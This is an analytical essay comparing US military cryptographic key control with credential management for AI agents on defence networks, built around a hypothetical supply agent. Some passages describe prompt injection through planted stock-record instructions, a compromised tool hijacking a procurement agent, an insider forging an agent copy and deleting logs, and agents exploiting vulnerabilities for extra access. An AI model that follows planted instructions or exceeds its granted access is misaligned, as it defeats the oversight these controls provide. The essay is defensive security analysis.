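# Military cryptographic key control as a model for AI agent credentials

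## Cryptographic keys, agent credentials and classified networks

Communications security, or COMSEC, is the set of measures that keep adversaries from reading, forging or exploiting communications. Much of it depends on encryption, which uses keys, strings of secret data that set up the equipment at each end of a link. Anyone who obtains the key can read the traffic, however good the equipment is. Armed forces therefore control each key through a fixed routine. Named people are responsible for it, accounts list it by serial number, and it has a set replacement date. The most sensitive kinds must be handled by two people together. Witnesses are present when a key is destroyed, and anyone who loses one must report it. In the United States, the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the national policy for this routine.

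The same armed forces now use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by working through other computer systems. An agent needs a credential to get into those systems. Like a cryptographic key, most forms of credential are small pieces of secret data that do harm in the wrong hands. It is an open question whether the rules for controlling keys would suit agent credentials. No published official policy appears to apply those rules to AI agents, so any comparison of the two is analysis, not a description of existing practice.

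### What a key does

The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), a US interagency body, maintains the government's standard vocabulary for the subject. Its *National Information Assurance (IA) Glossary* (2006), an old edition, defines a key as usually "a sequence of random or pseudorandom bits" that sets up, and periodically changes, the operations of encryption equipment. In a radio, roughly, an operator loads the key, and the radio combines it with the outgoing speech or data by a fixed procedure and transmits the scrambled result. A receiving radio with the right key reverses the procedure. An adversary who knows the procedure, perhaps from a radio captured without its key, still cannot recover the speech or data from the signal.

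*Techniques for Communications Security* (2020), the Department of the Army's manual for users of the equipment, divides keys into two general types. One is traditional key, where both ends of a circuit hold the same key, which encrypts at one end and decrypts at the other. Stations that hold a common key form a cryptographic net, or cryptonet. A cryptonet can be as small as a link between two points or as large as a wide area network, and it can span several communications networks.

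If thirty radios share a key, the loss of any one copy exposes the traffic of all thirty. A message that decrypts properly shows that the sender has the key, but the encryption doesn't show which station sent it. The Army has the controlling authority, the official who directs such a group of stations, or net, keep it as small as the mission allows. This reduces both problems but doesn't eliminate them.

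Asymmetric keys come in pairs, with a private key that one holder keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. Two parties can use their pairs to agree on a fresh key for a conversation without first sharing a secret. A holder can also sign a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. The Army's asymmetric keys include a message signature key, which lets a recipient establish who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, and makes it hard for the sender to disown it later. A certificate is a digitally signed document that binds a public key to an identity, so that anyone checking a signature knows whose it is. If someone steals a private key, its holder's conversations and signatures are at risk, but other holders' private keys remain secret.

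### Red and black key

Keys have to travel from the place that makes them to the equipment that uses them, and to protect them on the way, they are usually encrypted under a second key. COMSEC staff call a key in usable, unencrypted form a red key, and its encrypted form a black key.

The Department of the Army's handling rules depend on whether a key is encrypted (black) or unencrypted (red). The device that issues keys to a unit outputs them in black form, and the unit may take red output only to meet a mission-critical requirement. Staff can then e-mail the black key to its user as an attachment over the SECRET Internet Protocol Router Network (SIPRNET), a military network for information classified up to secret. The user has a portable fill device, which stores keys and loads them into encryption equipment. It already holds a second key, which it uses to decrypt the black key. Until then,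 the Army treats the package as non-cryptographic. After decryption, the full safeguarding, control and accounting requirements for red key apply, unless the decryption takes place inside a machine from which nobody can extract the unencrypted key.

Wrapping a key in this way leaves a second key to keep secret. Somebody must have delivered that key earlier, by a safer route, and it carries the same classification as the key it protects. Black keys still carry some risk, and the Army advises against sending even encrypted keys over unclassified or multinational networks.

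### AI agents and their credentials

An AI agent is a program that plans and carries out a series of steps toward a goal it is given, using other systems as it goes. Most are now built on large language models. A program that checks the stock of spare parts, finds it low and places an order is an agent in this sense, unlike a chatbot that only answers a question about parts.

Official usage of "agent" is looser. *Launch of Agent Designer*, from the Department of War (the newer name for the Department of Defense), announces a tool that lets all department personnel make custom agents without writing code. These agents can perform multi-step tasks, draw on several sources of data and be shared with whole teams. The department's examples include after-action reports and memos made from images, so some of these agents are probably closer to a chatbot with standing instructions than to a program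 that places orders.

An agent that acts on other systems needs a credential, which is a secret, token or certificate that proves its identity or authority. For example, the agent sends a request to a stock database and attaches the credential. The database server checks that the credential is genuine and current, looks up what it permits, and either carries out the request or rejects it. The language model has no authority of its own, so all of the agent's permissions in the database come from the credential. Programs were given access in their own right long before AI agents existed, and CNSS already included programs, processes and other systems among the authorised parties in its 2006 definition of access control.

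A bearer token is a credential that works for whoever presents it. With proof of possession, the receiving system also checks that the presenter holds the matching private key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. Token standards and machine certificates support both methods. A traditional key is like a bearer token because any compatible radio with a copy of the key can join the net.

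### Where US military agents run

A classified network carries information that the government has formally decided must be protected from unauthorised disclosure. The US military grades its network environments by impact level (IL). IL5 covers controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified. IL6 covers information classified up to secret. IL7 supports highly restricted data, though Breaking Defense (2026) calls the label semi-official.

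Most of the agents for which public figures exist are on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini cleared for IL5 (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). On 26 June 2026, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2026) reported that over 1.6 million personnel had used the platform and had deployed "hundreds of thousands of AI agents" within its first six months. That agent count is vague. At about the same time, Cameron Stanley, the head of the office, gave a more cautious count of more than 100,000 custom agents, along with 1.7 million users (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). He may have been counting only one kind of agent, or only those still in service.

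The latest exact count is from April, when a Pentagon official quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) reported over 103,000 agents and more than 1.1 million agent sessions in about the first five weeks of Agent Designer. That is about eleven sessions per agent, so many of the agents were probably experiments that someone opened a few times. Use of the platform as a whole has kept growing. In September, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly user count equal to about two thirds of the department's three million people.

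All of this appears to be unclassified work. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) described the list of approved tools as one for unclassified work when an OpenAI product joined it at the end of August. Edwards wrote in July that GenAI.mil already hosted commercial models at IL6 and IL7, but that looks like a confusion with a separate set of agreements, because Stanley, in the same talk, said the department was "looking at" higher classification levels.

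Those agreements date from May 2026. The War Department announced in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle would deploy their AI on its IL6 and IL7 networks for "lawful operational use". A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight were already on contract while others were still settling details. Federal News Network reported in *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* that it was unclear when the models would become available on those networks. Anthropic, which is not part of the agreements, had already put its models on the Pentagon's classified systems before a dispute over their military use led Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to designate the company a supply chain risk.

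The agreements concern models, and the department's release gives no number of agents for the classified networks. Later news suggests that there will be more agents and that they will do more. In October 2026 Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said that his command was creating "an agent workforce" for the Army's part of the defence network. According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), the effort began in April with a handful of roles, such as exploitation analyst and data engineer, and the command has since mapped out a full cyber protection team of agents. Eubank said that a human still checks all of the agents' work. The command plans to widen their autonomy gradually as they prove reliable.

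### The supply agent

The supply agent and its numbers are hypothetical. The agent reads stock records and submits resupply orders on a SECRET network. It runs in 200 copies, and each copy gets a new credential every 15 minutes, 24 hours a day.

Each copy therefore uses four credentials an hour, or 96 a day. The 200 copies use 19,200 a day, or about seven million a year. Only 200 are valid at any moment if each one expires as the next one starts. By comparison, the keys an Army account uses to wrap other keys for transfer usually last a quarter or a year.

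Stock records that may seem too routine for a SECRET network become more sensitive when combined. The Department of the Army lists logistics data among the business and administrative information for which it ordinarily accepts encryption that meets the civilian federal standard. In November 2026 Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom gave a hypothetical example, reported in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. An AI system with proper access to maintenance schedules, supply chain information, equipment readiness data and deployment information is asked which units are most likely to have readiness problems over the next 60 days, and it works out an answer that no single document contained. Lee sells security products, but the inference is easy to make and an adversary would value the result.

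### Exposing messages and permitting action

A lost traffic key mostly exposes messages, whereas a lost or misused agent credential lets someone act. An adversary who gets the key for the thirty radios can read the messages sent under it, including any recorded earlier, but does harm only by acting on what they reveal, for example by laying an ambush. Now suppose a thief copies one of the supply agent's credentials, a bearer token with nine minutes left to run. The thief can read the stock records that the agent may read, and can also order pallets of batteries to a depot that doesn't need them. The ordering system passes the order on because the credential is valid.

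Replacing the secret also has different effects in the two cases. A new radio key protects future messages, but the adversary can still use the old key to decrypt recorded ones for as long as their contents matter. The stolen credential is useless after nine minutes, but the batteries are already on their way, and somebody has to find the false orders among the real ones and cancel them.

This kind of harm can occur without a theft. If the supply agent misreads its data, or follows an instruction someone planted in a stock record, it places bad orders under a valid credential. A radio has no comparable failure, because its operator chooses what to transmit.

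The contrast narrows considerably for military keys that authenticate orders. CNSS included the authenticity of telecommunications in its definition of COMSEC, and authentication information in its definition of keying material. In challenge and reply, an old procedure, one station asks another to prove its identity by giving the correct reply. An adversary who has the secret used to produce the replies can pass the challenge and order a convoy onto the wrong road. The glossary's term for putting deceptive messages into an opponent's communications is imitative communications deception. A stolen message signature key may be worse, because it gives the recipients of a false order apparent proof of who issued it. Even an ordinary shared traffic key permits some of this deception, because a station that can listen on the net can usually also transmit.

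The remaining difference depends on whether a person reviews the false instruction before it takes effect. The convoy order reaches an officer, who may find it odd and call back. The resupply order reaches a program that checks only a credential and the fields of a form. If a supply clerk must approve each order before anything ships, a stolen agent credential is about as dangerous as a stolen means of authentication, and perhaps less so. If orders ship automatically, the thief can submit as many as the system will accept in nine minutes, with nobody in a position to notice anything odd. Army Cyber Command's arrangement is for now similar to the one with the clerk, because a human checks all of its agents' work, but each extension of the agents' autonomy would move it closer to automatic shipping. In either case, the key that authenticates an order is a closer military precedent for an agent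 credential than the key that encrypts a message.

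## How software and AI agents are given credentials today

Before issuing the supply agent its 15-minute credential, the credential system has to verify that the request comes from the supply agent. Traditionally, whoever installs a program gives it a password or secret key to prove its identity. The secret is stored in a file, and anyone who can read the file can pose as the program. If the file is encrypted, the program needs another secret to decrypt it, and that secret also has to be protected, as with black keys.

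Engineers who run large numbers of programs have a different solution called workload attestation, where a workload is a running program. The system that issues credentials uses evidence the program does not supply to determine what the program is and where it runs, so nobody has to install a secret in it beforehand.

### One certificate, step by step

The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is an open standard for giving programs identities in this way. SPIRE, its most common implementation, would issue a certificate to one copy of the supply agent roughly as follows.

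An administrator first registers a rule with a central identity server. The rule lists the properties that identify the supply agent, such as the user account it runs under, the fingerprint of its program file and the machines it may run on. It also gives the name the server should issue when all these properties match. When one of those machines starts up, a helper process on it contacts the server and proves which machine it is on, for example with a key that the manufacturer built into a security chip.

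The copy of the agent then starts and connects to the helper over a channel that exists only inside the machine. Instead of requiring a password, the helper uses the operating system to identify the process at the other end, looks up that process's account and program file, and compares them with the registered rules. If they match, the helper generates a new pair of keys and sends the public one to the identity server. The server signs a certificate that binds this key to the supply agent's name and expires after 15 minutes. The private key never leaves the machine. The helper repeats the exchange shortly before the certificate expires, so the old and new certificates overlap.

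The agent can now open an encrypted connection to the stock database using mutual TLS. Ordinary TLS, which web browsers use, normally checks only the website's identity. In mutual TLS, each side presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key.

Nobody takes part in this process after the administrator registers the rule. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Federal Cyber Leaders Grapple With Growing Nonhuman Identity Risks*, Austin Clark, a security architect at the US Transportation Department, described the life of a non-human identity as "register-renew-revoke" and said that agencies have to automate all three phases. Each copy of the supply agent needs 96 renewals a day, so manual renewal seems impractical.

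Attestation depends on the operating system, so an intruder who controls a machine can make another process look like the supply agent and collect valid certificates for as long as that control lasts. Attestation identifies only the program, but the supply agent's orders also depend on a language model, which may run on a different server, and on the text of the stock records the agent has just read. The helper examines neither the model nor the records, so a copy of the agent that is following a planted instruction gets the same certificate as any other copy.

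### Tokens, audiences and scopes

This kind of certificate shows which program is calling, but it usually doesn't list what the program may do. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for granting access, handles permissions with a separate credential, the access token. OAuth was originally designed to let a person allow one application to use data held by another without handing over a password. The person logs in to an authorisation server and approves the request, and the server issues a token that covers what the person approved. This is delegation, and a supply clerk could use it to give an agent access while at work.

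The supply agent runs around the clock, and at night there may be no clerk to approve its requests. OAuth has a second procedure for programs that act on their own authority. The agent presents its certificate to the authorisation server, which looks up the permissions an administrator has set for it and issues a token.

The token is often a short signed text that lists its issuer, holder and expiry time. It should also list an audience, which is the service that may accept it, and a scope, which is the set of actions it permits. When the agent submits an order, the ordering system verifies the signature and checks that it is the named audience, that the token has not expired, and that the scope covers placing orders. It can do this quickly because it doesn't need to contact the authorisation server, but a token that an administrator withdraws early may keep working until it expires. This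 is one reason to keep token lifetimes short.

The thief in the earlier example had a token that worked at both the stock database and the ordering system. With audience restriction, the supply agent would carry a separate token for each, and a thief who copied the database token could read stock records but couldn't order batteries. The agent would use 38,400 tokens a day instead of 19,200, but this would add little work because software issues them.

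Scopes are often coarse. A scope called "submit orders" allows an order for ten batteries or for ten thousand. Rich Authorization Requests, a newer extension to OAuth, can put finer limits into a token, such as a class of item, a maximum quantity and a list of depots. Somebody still has to set those limits, and the ordering system has to enforce them.

### Tying a token to its holder

An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which means anyone who holds it can use it. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an extension to OAuth, binds the token to a private key and requires the client to prove that it holds that key. A token bound this way is called sender-constrained.

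The agent generates a pair of keys and uses the private one to sign its request for a token. The authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. Each time the agent uses the token, it attaches a newly signed statement containing the type of request, the address of the service, the time, a number the agent has not used before, and a fingerprint of the token. The service checks the signature and compares the public key with the fingerprint in the token.

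This would have stopped the thief with nine minutes left if the thief had copied only the token. But an intruder on the agent's own machine can have the agent's software sign the statements. The standard statement also omits the body of the request, so it shows that the agent sent something to the ordering system at a certain time but not how many batteries it ordered. An auditor who has to verify the quantity needs another source, such as a signature over the whole order.

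### How people actually equip their agents

Many people who deploy agents use little of this. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo are identity specialists at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the civilian side of the US government. NIST's *Back to the Future*, their August 2026 post, describes common practice. Their main complaint is that agents are bringing back mistakes that security staff have spent decades trying to eliminate.

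One of these is sharing credentials. People give an agent their own login, both at work and at home, because it is the quickest way to get the agent into their data. The logs then record the agent's actions as the person's. If a clerk gave the supply agent their login, an auditor checking an order placed at three in the morning could not tell from the log whether the clerk or the agent had placed it. Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

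Developers often repeat another old mistake by giving an agent a static API key, a fixed string that a service accepts from any program that sends it. The key doesn't prove who is calling, commonly gives access to everything the service offers, and may remain valid for years. Fisher and Galluzzo report that such keys and tokens are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. They add that many agents exist only for one task, while their credentials last much longer.

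Modern tokens do not by themselves prevent overly broad access, because an administrator can give them broad permissions just as easily. This matters more with an agent than with a conventional program, because an agent with a general instruction may try several routes to its goal and use data or tools that nobody expected. The two NIST authors also warn that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may exploit a vulnerability or pick up a stray credential, and so gain more access than it was given. If they are right, narrowly scoping the supply agent's token is not enough, and someone must also remove stray credentials from the machines it can reach.

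Developers also like to run agents on their own computers under their own user accounts. The agent can then do anything the developer can, under the developer's name, and the organisation has trouble keeping a central list of its agents. The paper proposes putting such agents in a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can access. It cautions against relying instead on a person to approve each step, because people who receive too many requests start approving them without thinking.

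Fisher and Galluzzo drew on public comments to NIST and conversations with industry, and they give no figures for how common these habits are. The OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body, similarly told NIST in March that current AI practices frequently violate foundational security principles. It promotes identity standards, so one would expect it to find them neglected. Still, static keys in configuration files are familiar to people who build quick software demonstrations.

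### NIST's unfinished guidance

NIST has not yet turned this advice into finished guidance for agents. On 5 February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds demonstration systems with industry, published a concept paper titled *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents and invited comments by 2 April. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference programme entry *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which calls the project "planned".

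NIST's own page for the project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, is more tentative. (SI, for super intelligence, is the page's new term for AI.) In mid-November 2026, it still described the project as "potential" and listed its status as soliciting comments. The NCCoE had released a summary of the responses and was taking further comments on a rolling basis. It was still asking whether a demonstration would be the best way to address the problem, and had not yet drafted a project description.

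A separate NIST inquiry into the security of AI agents drew filings from companies including Okta, Cloudflare and Ericsson. The think tank Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarizes the filings and reports a consensus that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but are incomplete for agents. The companies also agreed that agents need unique credentials that can be revoked quickly, which is unsurprising because several of them sell identity or security services.

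NIST Interagency Report 8587, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), is the document most relevant to the supply agent's tokens. It covers how agencies and cloud providers should protect tokens. NIST published an initial draft on 22 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026, asking among other things how long tokens and the keys that sign them should last. Fisher and Galluzzo still called it a draft in August, and no final version appears to have come out since. According to the consultancy KPMG, additional guidance tailored to AI agents is to follow.

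The signing key deserves more attention than any single token. One key at the authorisation server could sign all 19,200 of the supply agent's tokens in a day, along with those of every other agent the server handles. Someone who stole it could forge tokens for any of those agents, with any scope. Galluzzo said in Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era* that a compromised signing key makes attacks much harder to detect and deal with, and that organisations should destroy signing keys after rotating them out of use. Signing keys resemble military keys much more closely than tokens do, in that there are few of them, they last far longer than 15 minutes, and the loss of one affects every service that trusts it.

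### Certificates on classified networks

US law exempts national security systems, including the classified networks, from NIST's ordinary standards. CNSS sets the certificate rules for these systems, and each department adds its own.

A public key infrastructure (PKI) consists of the authorities, equipment and rules an organisation uses to issue and withdraw certificates, which are signed by a certification authority. CNSS established a PKI for national security systems to fill the gap between the federal government's unclassified PKI and the one the Intelligence Community runs for highly classified networks. CNSS's *Instruction for National Security Systems Public Key Infrastructure X.509 Certificate Policy* sets the minimum standards. In a directive archived in 2013, CNSS also required every agency with a Secret-level network to plan how it would issue these certificates and use them to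 authenticate users and strengthen access control.

The Department of Defense (DoD) has long issued certificates to machines as well as people. It uses the term "non-person entities" for things with their own digital identities, such as web servers, routers and applications. On SIPRNET, its Secret network, DoD operates certification authorities under the public key infrastructure (PKI) for national security systems. Its PKI instruction separately covers certificates from outside the department on that network, and DoD lists other federal agencies, cleared contractors and partner nations as possible sources.

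In one type of classified system, nearly all the certificates belong to machines. NSA allows agencies to protect classified traffic with two layers of commercial encryption, one inside the other, each with its own certification authority. NSA's key management requirements (2019) require both authorities to issue only non-person entity certificates, except where one kind of user device needs a user's certificate for the inner layer.

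The supply agent is an application, but it only partly fits the existing category of non-person entities. In Nextgov's *Federal zero trust faces challenges with AI agents*, Jim St. Clair and Adam McBride, who work on federal identity management, argue that the federal framework treats non-person entities as devices and service accounts, and that the category was not designed for something that sets its own sub-goals. They expect most agencies to register agents as service accounts by default, because the tools and review boards for doing so already exist. A service account is a login for a program, and in practice it often has broad permissions and a password that staff seldom change.

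St. Clair and McBride also cite a working group's calculation that 1,000 agents could generate about 7.4 million authentication events a day. At that rate, the supply agent's 200 copies would authenticate about 1.5 million times a day, using each 15-minute credential about 77 times. They say that no agency's existing identity systems could handle the load of 1,000 agents. That load averages about 86 events a second, which large commercial services comfortably exceed, so their other point, that the systems don't record on whose behalf and under what authority an agent acted, is probably more serious.

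Certificates for routers and servers also change far less often than every 15 minutes. For the supply agent, the department could plausibly give a longer-lived certificate to a local identity server, which would then issue the short-lived ones by attestation. The department would have to authorise that server to sign certificates that other systems on the network trust, and the server's signing key would then need the strictest protection.

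### Guidance from CISA and its allies

The most detailed official advice on agents comes from six cyber security agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, including NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA announced it on 1 May (CISA, 2026). The advice is not binding, but NSA encouraged organisations that use agents, including those in the defence sector, to adopt it.

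The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends that developers make each agent a distinct principal, with its own identity and its own keys or certificates. It says operators should keep a trusted registry of agents, periodically compare it with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't in it. No agent should be able to change its own privileges, and any delegation to another agent should have an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. The paper also recommends that systems check permissions each time an agent acts, because a permission checked only at startup may be out of date by the time someone exploits it.

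It is unclear whether "each agent" means each copy. Under SPIFFE, copies of a program usually share a name, though each can hold a different key. If all 200 copies are named "supply agent", the log will record that the supply agent placed an order but may not record which copy did. Giving each copy its own name would fix this but would make the registry longer.

The agencies also recommend mutual TLS between agents and services "to ensure non-repudiation", which overstates what it does. Mutual TLS establishes who is at each end of a connection but leaves no signed record of what they sent. An operator who wants to prove later that a particular copy of an agent ordered 400 batteries needs signed orders or a log that the agent cannot alter.

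One of their examples resembles the supply agent. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, and uses it to modify contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each action. Narrower permissions would help here, but a token tied to its holder would not, because the rightful holder is sending the requests.

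The guidance also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading would rule out the supply agent, because its stock records are classified. However, the War Department's agreements to put commercial AI on its secret networks suggest that it is willing to use AI for sensitive work.

### Least privilege and a common identity system

Fisher and Galluzzo believe that secure protocols for agents will be built on today's identity standards. They accept that the standards will have to develop, but they think organisations can already issue short-lived, tightly scoped credentials and mostly fail to do so. CISA and its partners similarly advise organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks.

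*Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports remarks on zero trust by Douglas Cossa, the Intelligence Community's chief information officer, at a conference on 10 August 2026. Zero trust is the principle that a system should verify every request, even one from inside the network. Cossa said that security staff had been working toward least privilege, which gives each user only the access a task requires, but are now giving an agent "everything it needs to be operating independently". He said that this could succeed only if it started from a common identity system, and that the government has no unified system across agencies for identifying agents.

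These positions conflict less than they appear to, because Fisher and Galluzzo are talking mainly about technical standards, while Cossa's missing identity system is mainly an organisational problem. A protocol can carry an agent's name from one agency to another, but the second agency still has to decide whether to trust the first agency's identification. This problem is large on JWICS, the Intelligence Community's top secret network. *Intelligence Community CIOs Warn Autonomous AI Agents Are Reshaping Cyber Threat Landscape* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency's chief information officer told the same conference that about 600 organisations connect to the network and that agents there need clearly defined limits. Executive Gov's *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption* reported that the agency is preparing its own AI tool, ChatDIA, to support agents.

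The disagreement about least privilege depends on whether anyone can say in advance what an agent will need. This is easy for the supply agent, which needs to read certain stock records and submit certain orders. An administrator can write those permissions into a token today. It is harder for an agent that must find anything on the network that bears on a foreign missile programme. Its useful sources are unknown until it has looked, so an administrator must either grant broad access at the start or have something approve each new source as the agent comes to it. Cossa's worry applies to this second agent, but his remedy, a firm identity combined with fine-grained permissions, is close to what Fisher and Galluzzo recommend.

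Cossa's office has invested in an identity management service for the whole community and planned to begin testing tools in operational settings in autumn 2026. By mid-November there appeared to be no public report that testing had begun, which is weak evidence that it had not, since intelligence agencies often start such work without announcing it. The supply agent could work without the new service for some time because the Defense Department already runs the certification authorities on the network it uses. It would need a similar service once it had to place orders with another agency's system.

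## Naming the people who answer for a key

An identity system can establish which program placed an order, but somebody still has to answer for the program. Before a military unit receives its first key, its commander names in writing the people who will be responsible for the key.

### Setting up an account

Those people run a COMSEC account, a numbered administrative unit that holds keys and encryption equipment. The U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017) describes how a unit gets one. The unit first looks for a nearby account that could supply it. If there is none, the next commander up confirms that the unit needs its own account and has adequate storage. The controlling authority for each key must normally approve the unit as a holder. The commanding officer appoints a manager and at least one alternate, and the Navy's central COMSEC office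 then assigns an account number. This takes at least 45 days, and the unit can't receive keys until it has the number.

The request also sets the highest classification the account may hold, and everyone who manages the account needs a clearance at that level. A commander has to plan ahead when choosing the level because, on the equipment the manual covers, changing it later wipes every electronic key in the account.

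Only the current commanding officer may sign the appointment letters, and a new commanding officer has 60 days to sign new ones. Army commanders may let a subordinate sign on their behalf, but the Department of the Army does not let them delegate overall responsibility.

### Who does what

A traditional key, the kind a whole net shares, has a controlling authority. This official decides when the key takes effect, how long it stays in use and when the next one replaces it. Asymmetric keys belong to individual holders rather than a net, so the Army has a command authority for them instead. The command authority appoints user representatives and authorizes them to order keys. A user representative places orders with a central facility and tells the account manager what to expect.

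The account manager, formerly called the COMSEC custodian, receives, stores, records, issues and destroys the unit's keys. Alternates do the same work and must be ready to take over at any time. The U.S. Navy holds alternates and the manager equally responsible. Its commanders must appoint a new manager if the current one is away for more than 60 days.

A local element is a person or section that signs for a key and uses it, such as a ship's radio room. The Department of the Army requires a local element to be a US citizen with the right clearance, proper storage and a need for the key. By signing, the local element takes over responsibility for safeguarding the key, but the manager still accounts for it to the central office of record, which keeps the master list.

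The account has two more roles for looking after the workstation that connects it to the Key Management Infrastructure (KMI), the NSA-led system that generates, distributes and accounts for keys. The client platform administrator keeps the workstation running, and the manager may also do this job. The client platform security officer controls the machine's basic start-up settings and archives its audit data, the record of what people did on it. The security officer may hold no other KMI role.

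An Army account that holds top secret material has one manager and three alternates, partly because two people must be present whenever anyone handles that material. The manager must be at least an E-6 (staff sergeant) or a GS-7 civilian, and alternates must be at least an E-5 or a GS-5. All of them must complete two courses before appointment, one on managing an account and one on the workstation. Contractors may fill these posts if their contract authorises them to run an account.

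Other rules are looser in places. The U.S. Navy requires only one alternate, though it highly recommends two more at the top secret level. It bars contractors from being managers. A manager who cannot get a place on the 15-day course in time may complete it within 90 days of appointment. STIG Viewer's *COMSEC Training* (2026), a copy of part of a Defense Department security checklist, allows six months.

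The Navy probably sets minimum grades so that managers have enough authority to do the job properly. That includes refusing a key to someone who outranks them but isn't cleared for it.

### Why one person should not order, hold and audit

Suppose one sergeant runs a brigade's account and also manages its audit data. The sergeant generates next month's radio key for a company and loads it into two fill devices instead of one. The sergeant gives one device to the company, sells the other to a foreign buyer, and deletes the record of the second load. The radios work normally, and the list of keys is correct because the key is still there.

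The central office of record would probably not notice the extra copy, because Army accounts keep their own records of the keys they generate locally. The workstation's audit data may be the only trace of the copy, so the person who issues keys must not control that data. The Naval Communications Security Material System's *COMSEC Management for Commanding Officers Handbook* (2015) attributes this restriction to national policy, which bars both the account manager and the platform administrator from serving as security officer. The handbook recommends giving the job to the unit's information assurance officer, who already has the necessary background investigation.

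Although the list of roles separates ordering keys from holding them, one person can do both. The Department of the Army lets the account manager also be the user representative. The naval handbook even calls for more than one account manager to have ordering privileges, so that a unit doesn't run out of keys when somebody is away. The remaining check is that the command authority grants the privilege and the order goes to an outside facility. A dishonest manager could order a key the unit doesn't need but would have trouble hiding the order.

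An outside body, the Army's Communications Security Logistics Activity, also audits each account every 24 months. It counts all the accountable material and examines the records and physical security. It usually gives about 45 days' notice, which is enough time to put the records in order, but it may also audit without notice.

Naval auditors may not audit their own unit, and each must have served as a manager or primary alternate for at least a year. Under the Naval Communications Security Material System's *Communications Security (COMSEC) Material System (CMS) Central Office of Record (COR) Audit* (2017), an account fails if the auditors discover a single COMSEC incident, or if it has up to 120 items and more than ten major administrative errors. A failed account normally faces another audit within 90 days. Incidents that the unit has already reported don't count unless the same fault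 persists, so a manager who finds one has a good reason to report it before the auditors find it.

### Filling the roles for the supply agent

A SECRET network already has some of the people the supply agent would need. According to STIG Viewer's *Security and Cybersecurity Staff Appointment, Training/Certification and Suitability* (2026), each appointment order for security staff should set out the duties and training the post requires. The system's security manager and authorising official must both be US citizens. The authorising official decides whether the risk of running the system is acceptable. These people answer for the network as a whole, but may not answer for any particular agent. One plausible way to assign the COMSEC roles is as follows.

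| COMSEC role | Who might fill it for the supply agent | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling authority | The officer who owns the ordering system | Set the 15-minute lifetime and withdraw credentials in an emergency |
| Command authority | A senior logistics officer | Decide who may register agents and what permissions they may request |
| User representative | An administrator in the supply organisation | Register the rule that identifies the agent |
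| Account manager and alternates | The staff who run the identity server | Protect the signing key and keep the list of registered agents |
| Local element | The supply section that uses the agent | Sign for the agent and report anything wrong |
| Security officer | Someone with no other role in the system | Keep the audit logs |
| Outside auditor | A team from another command | Check the registrations, the logs and the signing key |

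Most of these assignments are straightforward because they concern the system that issues credentials, and that system changes slowly. In the 24 months between audits, the server would issue about 14 million credentials. Checking each one would be pointless, but an auditor could check who had changed the registration rules and whether anyone had approved the changes.

The separation of roles would probably be the hardest part to keep. In a small software team, the same administrator often registers programs, runs the identity server and has access to its logs. They could add a personal laptop to the list of machines allowed to run the supply agent, and start a 201st copy there. The server would give the extra copy a valid credential every 15 minutes. The administrator could then order whatever they liked, remove the laptop from the list and delete the log entries, much as the sergeant did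 with the second fill device. To prevent this, the organisation could require a second person to approve each change to the rules, and send the logs to a machine that the administrator cannot alter.

### Whether an agent can be a custodian

The table puts people in every role. Making the supply agent its own local element might save labour, with each copy signing for its credential and taking responsibility for it. The natural objection is that a custodian needs a clearance, a signature with legal consequences, and the ability to recognise and report a violation, all of which an agent lacks. If a custodian needs all three, lacking any one rules the agent out. As reasons for excluding the agent, the three differ a good deal in strength.

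Current rules exclude agents, which cannot hold a clearance or meet the Department of the Army's citizenship requirement. Investigators grant clearances after looking into a person's past to judge whether that person can be trusted with secrets. Software is approved for classified networks differently, by officials who assess the system and authorise it. The government could write a similar rule for agents that hold credentials.

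A clearance investigator can assume that a person who has been reliable for ten years will probably be reliable next week. Tests of the supply agent are weaker evidence of how it will behave next week, because a vendor may replace the model or somebody may plant an instruction in a stock record. An instruction that works on one copy may well work on all 200. So the lack of a clearance counts against the agent, but only until somebody has a better way to assess it.

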